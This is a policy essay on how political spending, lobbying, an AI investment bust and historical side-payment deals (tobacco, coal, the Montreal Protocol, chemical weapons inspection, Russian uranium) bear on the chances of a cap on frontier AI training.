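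Defense contractors gave just $7.7 million to campaigns, according to PaidForPolitics' *Who spends election money on defense spending and war policy?*. But NOTUS's *Defense Contractors Pump Big Money Into Congressional Campaign Accounts Amid Iran War* reports that some of the largest sums went to members of committees that make decisions about the industry. Election money is therefore a poor guide to the influence of an industry whose main customer is the government.

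### The 2026 midterms

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two rival networks, each with one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats.

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It also set out to punish lawmakers who push for state AI rules, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on the condition that none of it goes to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

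By the end of March 2026, AI and large technology companies had given $60 million to federal super PACs, by Claypool's count. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave about $50 million of that, nearly all to the super PAC Leading the Future. The firm mostly owns shares in young companies, not data centers, so protecting sunk infrastructure investment is probably not its main motive.

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million in his support. Bores lost despite the greater spending on his side. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on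 AI safety, so Leading the Future had defeated a lawmaker it wanted to punish but had not gained an ally. The RAISE Act remained law, and Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

After the primaries, the networks became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and thinks the networks had realized how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future mostly supported candidates in safe seats.

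The network's largest investment in a competitive race failed. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races also lost, though many of them would probably have lost anyway because Democrats did so well that night.

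OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. People close to OpenAI had provided a good deal of that money. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future and another $25 million to the pro-Trump super PAC MAGA Inc., according to Claypool. Another company that Altman co-founded gave MAGA Inc. $5 million.

### Why losing races does not mean losing in Congress

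A super PAC that loses a few close races may still have helped dozens of winning candidates. The candidates Leading the Future backed in safe seats will vote on AI bills regardless of the result in South Carolina, and they have a reason to listen to the group.

Donations seem to buy this kind of access. In an experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political group requesting meetings with 191 congressional offices. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the attendees were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when they expected donors. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed any votes.

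Super PACs can also influence legislators they never attack. A member of Congress considering sponsoring an AI bill might expect to survive an $8 million campaign against them in the next primary, but would have to spend months raising money to answer it. The threat is weaker if the super PAC keeps losing. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) makes this point about cryptocurrency super PACs, whose influence in Congress depends heavily on fear.

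Some of the industry's political money went to President Trump, although he was not on the ballot. Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry's early gifts to him brought it clear policy benefits. His administration has removed Biden-era safety rules, moved against state AI laws and approved sales of advanced chips to China. But the gifts can't fully explain these policies. In July 2024, before most of the gifts were made, the Republican platform had already promised to repeal Biden's main order on AI.

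Cryptocurrency companies developed this election strategy in 2024, when they spent more than $170 million. Their main super PAC, Fairshake, put $40.1 million into the Ohio race in which Senator Sherrod Brown lost to Bernie Moreno, according to The Nation. Fairshake took credit for the result, but Trump won Ohio by 11 points and Brown lost by less than four, so Brown might well have lost anyway.

Fairshake's reputation was useful even if undeserved. In July 2025 Congress passed the crypto industry's first major law, on digital tokens tied to the dollar, with votes from both parties. Mahoning Matters reports that the industry made major policy gains after its 2024 spending.

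The strategy worked less well the second time. White reports that the industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate in 2026, but he won. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races where they were favored but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

AI companies may find it hard to repeat the crypto industry's 2024 success. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Culpepper argues that businesses usually get their way on issues that voters ignore, but lose much of this advantage once voters start paying attention. Few voters in 2024 cared how the government classified digital tokens. By 2026, 70% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, according to a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center. A training cap is a more obscure issue than a data center, so companies might still be able to fight it without much public attention.

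### Whether money changes policy

Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues tried to answer this question in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). To include ordinary issues as well as famous ones, they drew a random sample of lobbyists from federal reports and asked what each had worked on most recently. This gave them 98 issues, which they followed from 1999 through 2002, interviewing more than 300 people.

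Policy didn't change at all on about 60% of the issues, but when it did, the change was usually large. The side with more money got what it wanted only about half the time. Defending the existing policy was a much bigger advantage than having more money.

Money had a weak effect partly because rich and poor groups often worked together, so the two sides of an issue could have similar resources, and partly because existing policy already reflects earlier lobbying. If an industry got the tax rule it wanted 20 years ago and the rule has not changed since, a study of four recent years will not show what the industry's money achieved.

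Research on campaign donations also finds small effects. In 2003, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In three out of four cases, donations had no significant effect or seemed to work in the wrong direction. They asked why companies gave so little if donations could buy policies worth billions.

Karam Kang (2016) offers a partial answer for lobbying. She collected data on the energy legislation that Congress considered in 2007 and 2008 and the energy sector's lobbying on it, then fitted a model in which companies on both sides choose how much to spend. She estimated that lobbying had a very small effect on whether a policy passed, but the policies were worth so much that the average return on lobbying was still over 130%. As with the Waxman-Markey climate bill, these figures are estimates from a model.

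The same reasoning suggests that AI companies could spend much more on lobbying than they do. Suppose a training cap would reduce OpenAI's $852 billion valuation by an eighth, or about $107 billion. Lobbying that made the cap 0.05 percentage points less likely would be worth about $53 million to its shareholders, 24 times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. Lobbying spending may be low now because a cap still seems unlikely, and it could rise quickly if Congress came close to passing one.

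### Blocking is easier than enacting

Opponents of a cap have the status quo advantage that Baumgartner and colleagues found, because there is currently no cap. A bill has to get through committees, both houses of Congress and usually a 60-vote hurdle in the Senate, and then the president has to sign it. If a bill faced five such stages and had an 80% chance at each, its overall chance would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Lobbying that cut the chance at each stage to 70% would roughly halve the overall chance, to about 17%, even though the bill would still be likely to pass any one stage. Opponents can also concentrate on the stage where the bill is weakest, since they only need to stop it once.

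But the AI industry also wants new laws, and then the advantage works against it. In July 2025 the Senate considered a budget bill with a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years. Several large AI companies and investors wanted a national policy like this, but senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that December, but an order cannot repeal them. Leading the Future was still campaigning for national rules a year later.

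A president can also restrict AI without waiting for Congress, as the June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models showed. Companies would then have to persuade one administration or win in court, and their allies in safe congressional seats would be less useful.

The advantage of the status quo is also not permanent. Baumgartner and colleagues found few small policy adjustments, because pressure tends to build until something forces policymakers to reconsider a subject. The AI industry could therefore block limits for years and then lose badly after one serious accident.

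### Lobbying in Brussels

Digital companies spend about €151 million a year lobbying the European Union, a third more than in 2023, according to a 2025 estimate by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence. Meta spends the most, at about €10 million. Like the American totals, these figures cover privacy, competition and many other subjects besides AI.

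The EU's AI Act already sets binding rules for the largest models, so companies that dislike them have to get the law changed or delayed. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the act's main obligations. In November the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI by up to 16 months. The US government had also pressed for looser rules, so it is hard to know how much the companies influenced the proposal.

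The proposal kept the main duties for companies that develop the largest models. Most of the companies that signed the letter use AI but do not train frontier models, and the rules for high-risk uses would affect many of them directly. A training cap would affect them only through the models they could buy, so fewer of them would have a reason to lobby against it.

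## What a collapse in AI investment would do to the chance of limits

AI companies can afford lobbyists and super PACs partly because investors expect AI revenue to keep growing quickly. If investors changed their minds, AI companies would have less money to fight limits on frontier AI. But governments might be busy rescuing the companies, and voters might decide that AI had never been worth worrying about.

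### How exposed the industry is

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one market more likely to spread to others. The Bank expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The hyperscalers' potential exposure is just over $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). This figure includes debt, leases, guarantees and purchase commitments, and is not a forecast of losses.

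The hyperscalers borrow because building AI infrastructure now costs more than their other businesses bring in. Stanciuc reported in October that the boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on operations and new assets than they take in. Most hyperscalers still have very high credit ratings, so they could keep borrowing for some time.

OpenAI has no older business to fall back on. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026), but it still had an operating loss of $10.9 billion (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). In October OpenAI put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Axios reported that the higher figure had counted sales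 through partners in full, so the correction did not reflect lost customers, but it added to talk of a bubble.

### How a fall in revenue would spread

Suppose an AI developer expects to earn $100 billion next year and has promised its cloud companies $80 billion for computing. Its customers then spend only $60 billion. If investors won't cover the gap, the developer has to renegotiate or default. If the cloud companies accept $50 billion, they lose $30 billion of revenue but still have to pay for the buildings and chips. They cut their orders for new chips, and the chip maker's sales fall too.

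Cloud companies that own shares in the developer would lose money on those shares and also lose the developer's spending on their services. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026) warns that such circular deals can make revenue forecasts look better than they are.

*Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements, describes a common arrangement in which a separate company builds the data center and borrows most of the money from private lenders, while the hyperscaler owns a minority share and promises to lease the site. The lenders are safe as long as the hyperscaler keeps paying rent. If it stopped, and a $10 billion site built with $8 billion of debt had fallen in value to $7 billion, the company's owners could lose their entire $2 billion and the lenders $1 billion. Insurers hold some of this debt, so ordinary savers could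 share the losses.

Utilities have contracts that require data centers to pay for a minimum amount of power, but US bankruptcy law lets a failed company abandon them. The utility would then have to claim its money alongside other creditors, and it would recover the full amount only if it had asked for enough security in advance.

In July the Bank of England modeled a collapse in which US share prices fell by 45% over six quarters. In that scenario, British output fell by 2.2 percentage points, but the losses were no larger than those British banks had survived in earlier stress tests. A bust on that scale would therefore look more like an ordinary recession than a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis, unless it coincided with another crisis, such as one in government debt.

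### Why a bust could make limits easier

A bust would reduce how much owners stand to lose from a limit. In the earlier example of a $10 billion data center, a limit cost the owner $9 billion, the difference between earning $12 billion from the data center and selling it for $3 billion. If a bust reduced the earnings to $5 billion and the sale price to $1 billion, the same limit would cost the owner $4 billion.

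In a bust, laboratories might also welcome a pause that applied to both them and their rivals. They race partly because getting ahead while others slow down is more profitable than slowing down together. But money for the next training run would be scarce and customers would pay less for a better model, so getting ahead might no longer be worth the cost.

But a bust would hurt some laboratories more than others. Google and Meta could pay for training with advertising revenue while OpenAI ran out of money. Google and Meta might then prefer to let OpenAI fail than to join a pause that would save it. The companies most in favor of a pause could have the least influence left.

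Public anger would probably raise the chance of limits less than it seems. *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues that Democrats could build a lasting majority after an AI collapse if they refused to rescue the industry. On the right, *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* (Horowitz, 2026) also opposes a rescue and notes that the bailouts of 2008 and 2009 helped create the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement. Both object to spending public money on AI companies, but a government could refuse to do that without limiting training at all.

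*House Democrats Propose Letting AI Companies Go Bankrupt* (Uniting Now, 2026) reports that Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters have proposed a resolution calling for failing AI companies to go through ordinary bankruptcy. This process would punish investors but could spread the technology. A bankruptcy court tries to get creditors as much money as possible, so a failed laboratory's models and chips could go to the highest bidder unless another law prevented it.

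### Why a bust could make limits harder

AI companies have already raised the idea of public support. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested a federal "backstop" for data center debt, then said the company was not seeking one. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout the same week. Later that month he warned that the country "can't afford to go backwards" on AI investment. The People United's campaign letter *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires* treats that remark as a sign that a rescue is coming.

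The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urges Democrats to rule out public money for the industry under any circumstances. If lenders believed such a promise, they would be more careful now, which could make a bust smaller. They may not believe it, because a government facing a recession has strong reasons to break its word. However, the Bank of England notes that high public debt would make a large rescue harder to afford.

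A government can also help AI companies without giving them cash. In November 2026 Congress was considering a bill to speed up construction permits. Raskin (2026) calls it a bailout in *The AI Bailout begins with BAAJA* because it would remove environmental rules that give the public a say over data centers. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) make a similar charge in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*. A permitting law is a bailout only in a loose sense, but politicians would find such help attractive in a recession because it costs little and could create construction jobs.

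If the government bought shares in failing AI companies, it would probably buy them cheaply and hope to sell them for more. A training cap would reduce that profit. But a company that needs money within days could hardly refuse conditions, and the government could make a cap one of them.

AI revenue can disappoint while models keep improving. OpenAI won customers in 2026 with better models and aggressive price cuts, according to The Straits Times. If competitors cut prices fast enough, investors could lose a lot of money even as the technology became more dangerous. Many people would still conclude from a bust that AI had been hype, which could be a serious mistake.

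Surplus chips are a more direct problem. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 95,000 H100s running for a month. At the early 2026 price of $2.35 an hour per chip, that would cost roughly $160 million. If a glut pushed the price down to $0.60, the run would cost about $41 million, and many more companies and governments could afford it. They would still need a cluster with fast connections and skilled researchers, though the collapse would leave some researchers looking for work.

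Buyers could also use cheap chips to run models that anyone can download. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes tests of one such model, Kimi K3, on a simulated attack against a company's network. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times. A bust would let more people run many copies of Kimi K3 at once, though it would not make the model more capable.

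### Why shrinking industries lobby harder

In *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying* (2007), the economists Richard Baldwin and Frédéric Robert-Nicoud argue that governments so often protect declining industries because owners in those industries keep what they win by lobbying, whereas in a growing industry newcomers compete the gains away.

Suppose a data center costs $10 billion, and investors will build one only if they expect it to earn at least $1 billion a year. In a boom, companies keep building until sites earn about that much. If the owners then lobby for and win a tax break worth $200 million a year per site, each site's earnings rise to $1.2 billion. The higher earnings lead new companies to build more sites, and competition pushes earnings back to $1 billion, so the owners' gain from lobbying is temporary.

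In a slump, each site might earn only $500 million. The same tax break would raise that to $700 million, still too little for anyone to build a new site. So the existing owners would keep the whole gain while the slump lasts, which gives them more reason to lobby for the tax break.

The argument also applies to a limit that costs each site $200 million a year. In a boom, the limit discourages construction until growing demand brings earnings back to $1 billion. In a slump, nobody is building new sites, so owners bear the cost until their sites wear out or demand recovers.

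This weakens the hope that a poorer industry would resist limits less, but frontier AI doesn't fit the model perfectly. Even in the current boom, newcomers struggle to get chips, power and researchers, so the leading companies probably already keep much of what they gain from lobbying. Chips also wear out or become obsolete within several years, after which the surviving companies would need new investment. And a company close to bankruptcy may lack the cash to lobby, however much it would gain.

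The theory predicts that owners in a shrinking industry will seek whatever raises their earnings without attracting new competitors. That could include some rules, such as a training cap that stopped price wars.

### What happened after earlier busts

In the 1840s British investors rushed to buy railway shares, and in 1846 Parliament authorized about 9,500 miles of new routes. Companies never built about a third of that mileage. By 1850 railway shares had fallen roughly two-thirds from their 1845 peak.

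Parliament's response dealt mainly with money. A law of 1850 made it easier for companies to abandon lines they had promised to build. After investigators found that the promoter George Hudson had paid dividends out of investors' capital, a House of Lords committee proposed independent audits. Railway companies, which had many friends and directors in Parliament, resisted, and Parliament didn't require standard accounts until 1868. Parliament had passed the most important rule for passengers in 1844, before the crash, when it required new lines to run at least one cheap train a day with covered carriages.

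Britain's railway network roughly tripled between 1843 and 1850. The bust ruined investors, but most of the new lines stayed in use, so it didn't reduce the country's dependence on railways.

The Nasdaq index, made up mostly of technology shares, fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Telephone companies had laid far more optical fiber than anyone needed. Enron, an energy company that had also traded internet capacity, collapsed in December 2001. In June 2002 the telecom company WorldCom admitted that it had hidden billions of dollars in costs, and President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act five weeks later.

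The act requires executives to certify their companies' accounts and created a board to oversee auditors. It did not restrict the internet or the building of networks. The US telecom regulator loosened some rules in 2003, partly to revive investment, when it decided that telephone companies need not give competitors access to new fiber lines to homes.

The surplus fiber passed to new owners at very low prices. Global Crossing listed $22 billion in assets when it went bankrupt in January 2002, yet a Singaporean state-owned company bought 61.5% of the reorganized business for $250 million. US officials first made the buyer accept security conditions, and a Hong Kong company that had planned to share the purchase withdrew. A government could similarly control who buys a failed AI company's chips, although chips, unlike the fiber, don't stay valuable for a decade.

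**The 2008 financial crisis.** Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The act required mortgage lenders to check that borrowers could repay, moved many derivatives trades into clearinghouses and created an agency to protect consumers. It restricted the products that had caused the damage, but those products were financial, so regulating finance also meant regulating the industry's main technology. An AI investment bust would more likely lead to rules on data center debt than to limits on frontier AI.

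Dodd-Frank also left much of the detail to regulators, who had to write nearly 400 rules, so banks could keep lobbying long after most voters had stopped paying attention. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for automatic stricter supervision of banks from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. The surplus houses also sold, some of them to investment firms that rented them out.

The rescue of the car makers is the best evidence that a bailout can help regulation. In May 2009, while General Motors and Chrysler were surviving on federal loans, ten car makers accepted a plan to raise average fuel economy to 35.5 miles per gallon by 2016. The industry had spent years in court fighting similar state rules. It got a single national standard in return, but the loans surely made refusal harder. The case only partly fits Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's theory, because the shrinking companies lobbied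 hard for money but then accepted the fuel economy rule.

However, conditions attached to rescue money can end once the money is repaid. Ten large banks repaid $68 billion in June 2009, partly to escape limits on executive pay. A cap on AI training would therefore have to be in a separate law to outlast the loans.

### Which kind of bust would help

The effect on limits would depend heavily on what caused the bust.

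| Cause | What the public might conclude | Probable effect on limits |
|---|---|---|
| Customers won't pay enough | AI was hype | Less demand for limits, and cheap chips for new buyers |
| Cheap models undercut the leaders | Anyone can build AI | Harder to enforce, even if companies want relief |
| Lenders run out of money or confidence | Investors were reckless | Rules on debt, and perhaps a pause that companies want |
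| An AI accident | AI is dangerous | The strongest demand for limits |

Something like the second case happened briefly in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that seemed to need much less computing. The AI Now Institute notes that Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value in a day. A longer sell-off would weaken the companies that oppose limits, but training that needs less computing would also make a compute cap easier to evade.

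If weak demand caused the bust, frontier training would slow for a while without any law. A cap would disrupt companies least then, because they would have few plans to exceed it, but it would also seem least necessary. A government could still use the slowdown to register existing chips and set a cap above the size of current training runs.

An accident would draw attention to the technology itself. In June 1889 a runaway train near Armagh, Ireland, killed about 80 people. Within three months Parliament gave the government power to require safer signaling and automatic brakes on passenger trains. Inspectors had recommended such measures for years, and they became law without a financial crash.

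But the 1889 law made trains safer without limiting how many could run or how fast. After an AI accident, governments might likewise demand better containment rather than limits on training. Woodward and Rogoyski already blame OpenAI's July 2026 attack on Hugging Face more on people's failure to isolate the models than on the models' abilities.

Nuclear power shows what can happen when an accident hits an industry that investors are already leaving. When the Three Mile Island plant partly melted down in March 1979, US utilities had been canceling reactors for years because electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected. Regulators stopped issuing operating licenses for nearly a year and then imposed stricter safety rules. Existing reactors mostly kept running, but utilities eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Few companies had reason to fight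 for new reactors because few wanted to build them. An AI accident during a collapse in investment would similarly create the most favorable conditions for a training cap that left existing models in use.

Governments can sometimes restrict AI without a bust or a disaster. In June 2026, during an investment boom, fears about hacking were enough to prompt export controls on two Anthropic models. But those controls did not cap training, so they are weaker evidence that a lasting limit could come about the same way.

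The chance of an international agreement would depend on which countries the bust hurt. If American investors pulled out while China's government kept paying for chips, US officials might favor a cap on both countries, but Chinese officials might see no reason to accept one. US officials could also respond by subsidizing AI to stay ahead. A bust that hurt both countries would make a mutual cap easier to agree on, as long as each could still check that the other wasn't buying up the surplus chips.

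## How an international agreement could compensate or win over the industry

Governments that want a training cap can offer its opponents side payments instead of waiting for a bust or an accident to weaken the opposition. A side payment is money, an exemption or another benefit meant to persuade a party to accept an agreement. Governments have made such offers to tobacco growers, coal companies, chemical makers and Russia's nuclear industry.

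### Buying out tobacco growers and coal companies

From the 1930s until 2004, the US government kept tobacco prices high by limiting how much farmers could sell. Farmers needed a quota to sell tobacco, and many quota owners had stopped farming and rented theirs out. When Congress ended the system, it promised owners $7 for each pound of quota and active growers $3. The Congressional Research Service (2005) expected a levy on tobacco manufacturers and importers to raise about $9.6 billion for these payments over ten years. Virginia Tech (2005) put the whole buyout at $10.14 billion, including $500 million to dispose of stored tobacco.

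Congress based its payments to tobacco quota owners on their 2002 quotas, according to a summary of the *Fair and Equitable Tobacco Reform Act of 2004*. That year was already over, so nobody could get a larger payment by expanding. The number of US farms growing tobacco fell from about 57,000 in 2002 to 16,000 in 2007, which left far fewer people with a reason to defend the crop.

But the buyout ended the limits on growing tobacco. Health groups had supported the payments in exchange for growers' acceptance of federal regulation of cigarettes. The Senate passed both parts together, but the final law contained only the payments, and the Food and Drug Administration did not gain the power to regulate cigarettes until 2009. A government that pays AI companies to accept a cap should put the payments and the cap in the same law.

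Germany agreed to compensate two companies that burn lignite, a soft brown coal, for shutting down their coal plants. Its coal law ends coal-fired electricity by 2038 and promises €2.6 billion to RWE and €1.75 billion to LEAG, according to the European Commission, which must approve such payments. LEAG's money covers the extra costs of closing early, including support for workers, and lost profits under a set formula, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*. Clean Energy Wire reports that the Commission accepted the payment because it considered the amount the minimum necessary.

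The companies also gave up legal claims, which spared the government years of lawsuits. Lexxion's *The European Commission's Opening Decision in the German Lignite Phase-Out Case* treats this as part of what the government paid for, though the article draws on a legal opinion written for LEAG. RWE later agreed to phase out lignite by 2030 for the same €2.6 billion, so the original compensation was probably generous.

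Germany held a series of auctions to pay the owners of hard coal plants to close them. Each owner bid the smallest payment it would accept. In the first auction, in 2020, owners agreed to close 4.8 gigawatts of capacity for €317 million. One of the plants, in Hamburg, was only five years old.

Coal regions received much more than the coal companies, up to €40 billion for transport, research institutes and other projects. An AI agreement could probably provide far less money for regions, because few people work at data centers.

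### What DuPont stood to gain from the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known case of an industry accepting international limits on its own product. The treaty restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays and clean circuit boards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light.

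DuPont owned more than half of US capacity to produce CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's, and it fought the first limits on them. It warned that the limits would endanger industries worth $8 billion a year and employing 200,000 Americans. It also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat.

The aerosol market collapsed anyway. Johnson Wax and other consumer companies began abandoning CFC sprays in 1975, and the US government banned most of them in 1978. That left American producers with too much capacity. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) show in *There's Money in the Air* that the inflation-adjusted price of CFCs then stayed flat for more than a decade.

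In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next summer two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause serious ozone loss, and in September 1986 the company announced its support for international limits. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already falling over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont said it would stop making CFCs.

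DuPont's executives said they had simply followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company also expected to profit. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and they were so hard to make that only a few large companies could compete. But nobody would buy them while CFCs were available, so the market depended on governments restricting CFCs. Customers had little reason to resist, since the coolant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

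Suppose a company sells 100 tonnes of CFCs at $1,000 a tonne and keeps 5% as profit, or $5,000. If it instead sells only 40 tonnes of the substitute, but at $7,000 a tonne, and keeps 15%, its profit rises to $42,000.

DuPont also feared that without a treaty, the United States would impose stricter limits unilaterally. A treaty would at least bind DuPont's European rivals, who had kept selling CFCs for aerosols after the American ban.

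DuPont's plans did not entirely work out. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning circuit boards altogether. Congress taxed CFCs, which captured some of DuPont's expected gains, and scheduled a ban on the most widely used substitute. AI companies that support a cap would also risk a later government making the cap less profitable for them.

### Whether substitutes or regulation came first

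Many accounts attribute the Montreal Protocol's success to the fact that substitutes were already available. Dialogue Earth notes that DuPont had identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005) also disputes the usual view that governments forced companies to innovate, and gives the companies' own technological power a central role.

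*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua 2023) tested this by counting US patents and scientific articles that mention 14 possible substitutes. Both counts were low and flat until 1987 and then rose steeply. Patents on the substitutes rose by about 400% relative to patents on other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone, or by 135% under a different statistical method. The increase was gradual, whereas companies that had been hiding finished inventions would have rushed to file patents when the treaty was signed.

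The two accounts can be reconciled, because chemists knew the substitute molecules but not whether they were safe to breathe or how to produce them cheaply. Companies dropped their research around 1981 because they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw no new rules coming. They resumed it once rules were likely. DuPont reported spending more than $30 million on alternatives in 1988, according to *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals and Legal Issues* (Hembra, 1989).

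In Dugoua's view, each modest limit made substitutes cheaper, which made the next limit easier to accept. The original treaty required a 50% cut, and three years later governments agreed to a complete phase-out.

A limit on training compute could push companies to develop better algorithms, which would weaken the limit. Governments would therefore have to steer research elsewhere, perhaps toward making existing models safer and more useful.

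### Permits, trade limits and a fund for poorer countries

The Montreal Protocol limited CFCs gradually. It froze production at 1986 levels from July 1989. The cuts came later, 20% about four years after the freeze began and 50% about nine years after. People could keep using the refrigerators and air conditioners they already owned.

In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency gave free tradable CFC permits to the five domestic producers and to importers, in proportion to their 1986 output. Hembra cites figures showing that US production of the two main CFCs grew by 11% and 14% in 1987, so a later base year would have rewarded that growth.

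Free permits can be worth more than the business they restrict. Suppose a producer sells 100 tonnes at $1,000 each and each tonne costs $900 to make, for a profit of $10,000. If a cap with free permits halves its output and the price rises to $1,500, its profit triples to $30,000.

The EPA worried that such windfalls would tempt producers to delay substitutes, but chose free permits because they were simple and clearly legal. The Federal Trade Commission's *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988) recommended auctions, partly because companies would otherwise waste money lobbying for more permits. Congress recovered some of the windfall through its tax on ozone-depleting chemicals, which raised $360 million in 1990 and over $1 billion in 1994, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance.

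The treaty also made it expensive for countries to stay out. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members and threatened to ban products made with CFCs. Dugoua thinks these measures made the agreement binding, because a company could not escape the limits by moving abroad.

An AI agreement could use chips in the same way. Barnett notes that a few factories make virtually all advanced AI chips, and only a handful of suppliers provide the memory for these chips and the most specialized machines for making them. If the countries that host these companies joined, they could refuse to supply any country that didn't. The threat would be weaker against China, which is building its own supply chain.

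Poorer countries objected that they had not caused ozone depletion, since rich countries consumed more than 80% of CFCs. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* gave them ten extra years to comply and let producers in other countries slightly exceed their limits to supply them. In 1990, richer countries agreed to create a fund to pay for the transition. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

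The Multilateral Fund had allocated $4.5 billion by June 2026, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. That is a modest price for near-universal membership, but countries still argue over the funding every three years. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which only $360 million is new money, the Ozone Secretariat reports. Technical advisers had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). A country that accepts limits in return for money can't be sure how much it will later receive.

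### Letting the industry help write the inspection rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, lets international inspectors into private chemical plants. The US industry's trade association advised the negotiators, and companies opened their plants for practice inspections. The final rules let a plant protect trade secrets, for example by covering sensitive equipment, if it finds another way to show it is complying.

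The Chemical Weapons Convention required members to stop trading certain chemicals with non-members. The American chemical industry estimated that it could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out, and it lobbied for the treaty. The Senate approved it in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

AI companies could help design ways to distinguish training from inference without exposing customer data or model details. Governments would need their own experts to check the companies' methods for gaps.

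Chemical companies had an easier decision, though, because they sold hardly any chemical weapons. The treaty mainly meant paperwork and some loss of privacy for them. Good inspection rules would remove one of the AI companies' reasons for opposing a cap, but the cap would still limit their growth.

### Buying the restricted material for civilian use

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia had hundreds of tonnes of bomb-grade uranium and very little money. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of it, enough for about 20,000 warheads. Russia diluted the uranium into reactor fuel and shipped the last of it in 2013. For much of that time, the fuel generated about a tenth of American electricity.

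Russia earned roughly $17 billion. US taxpayers paid little of that, because an American company bought the fuel and resold it to power plants. But deliveries stalled in the 1990s while the two sides argued over payment, until Congress provided $325 million to settle part of the dispute.

A government could similarly buy time on AI chips for medicine, weather forecasting or other science. Diluted uranium is useless in a bomb unless someone enriches it again, but a company could switch a chip from medical work back to frontier training the same day. These purchases would therefore support a cap only if inspectors could see how owners used the chips.

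### What the law may already require

The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use, and this would almost certainly apply to seized chips. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop that it required them to hand over.

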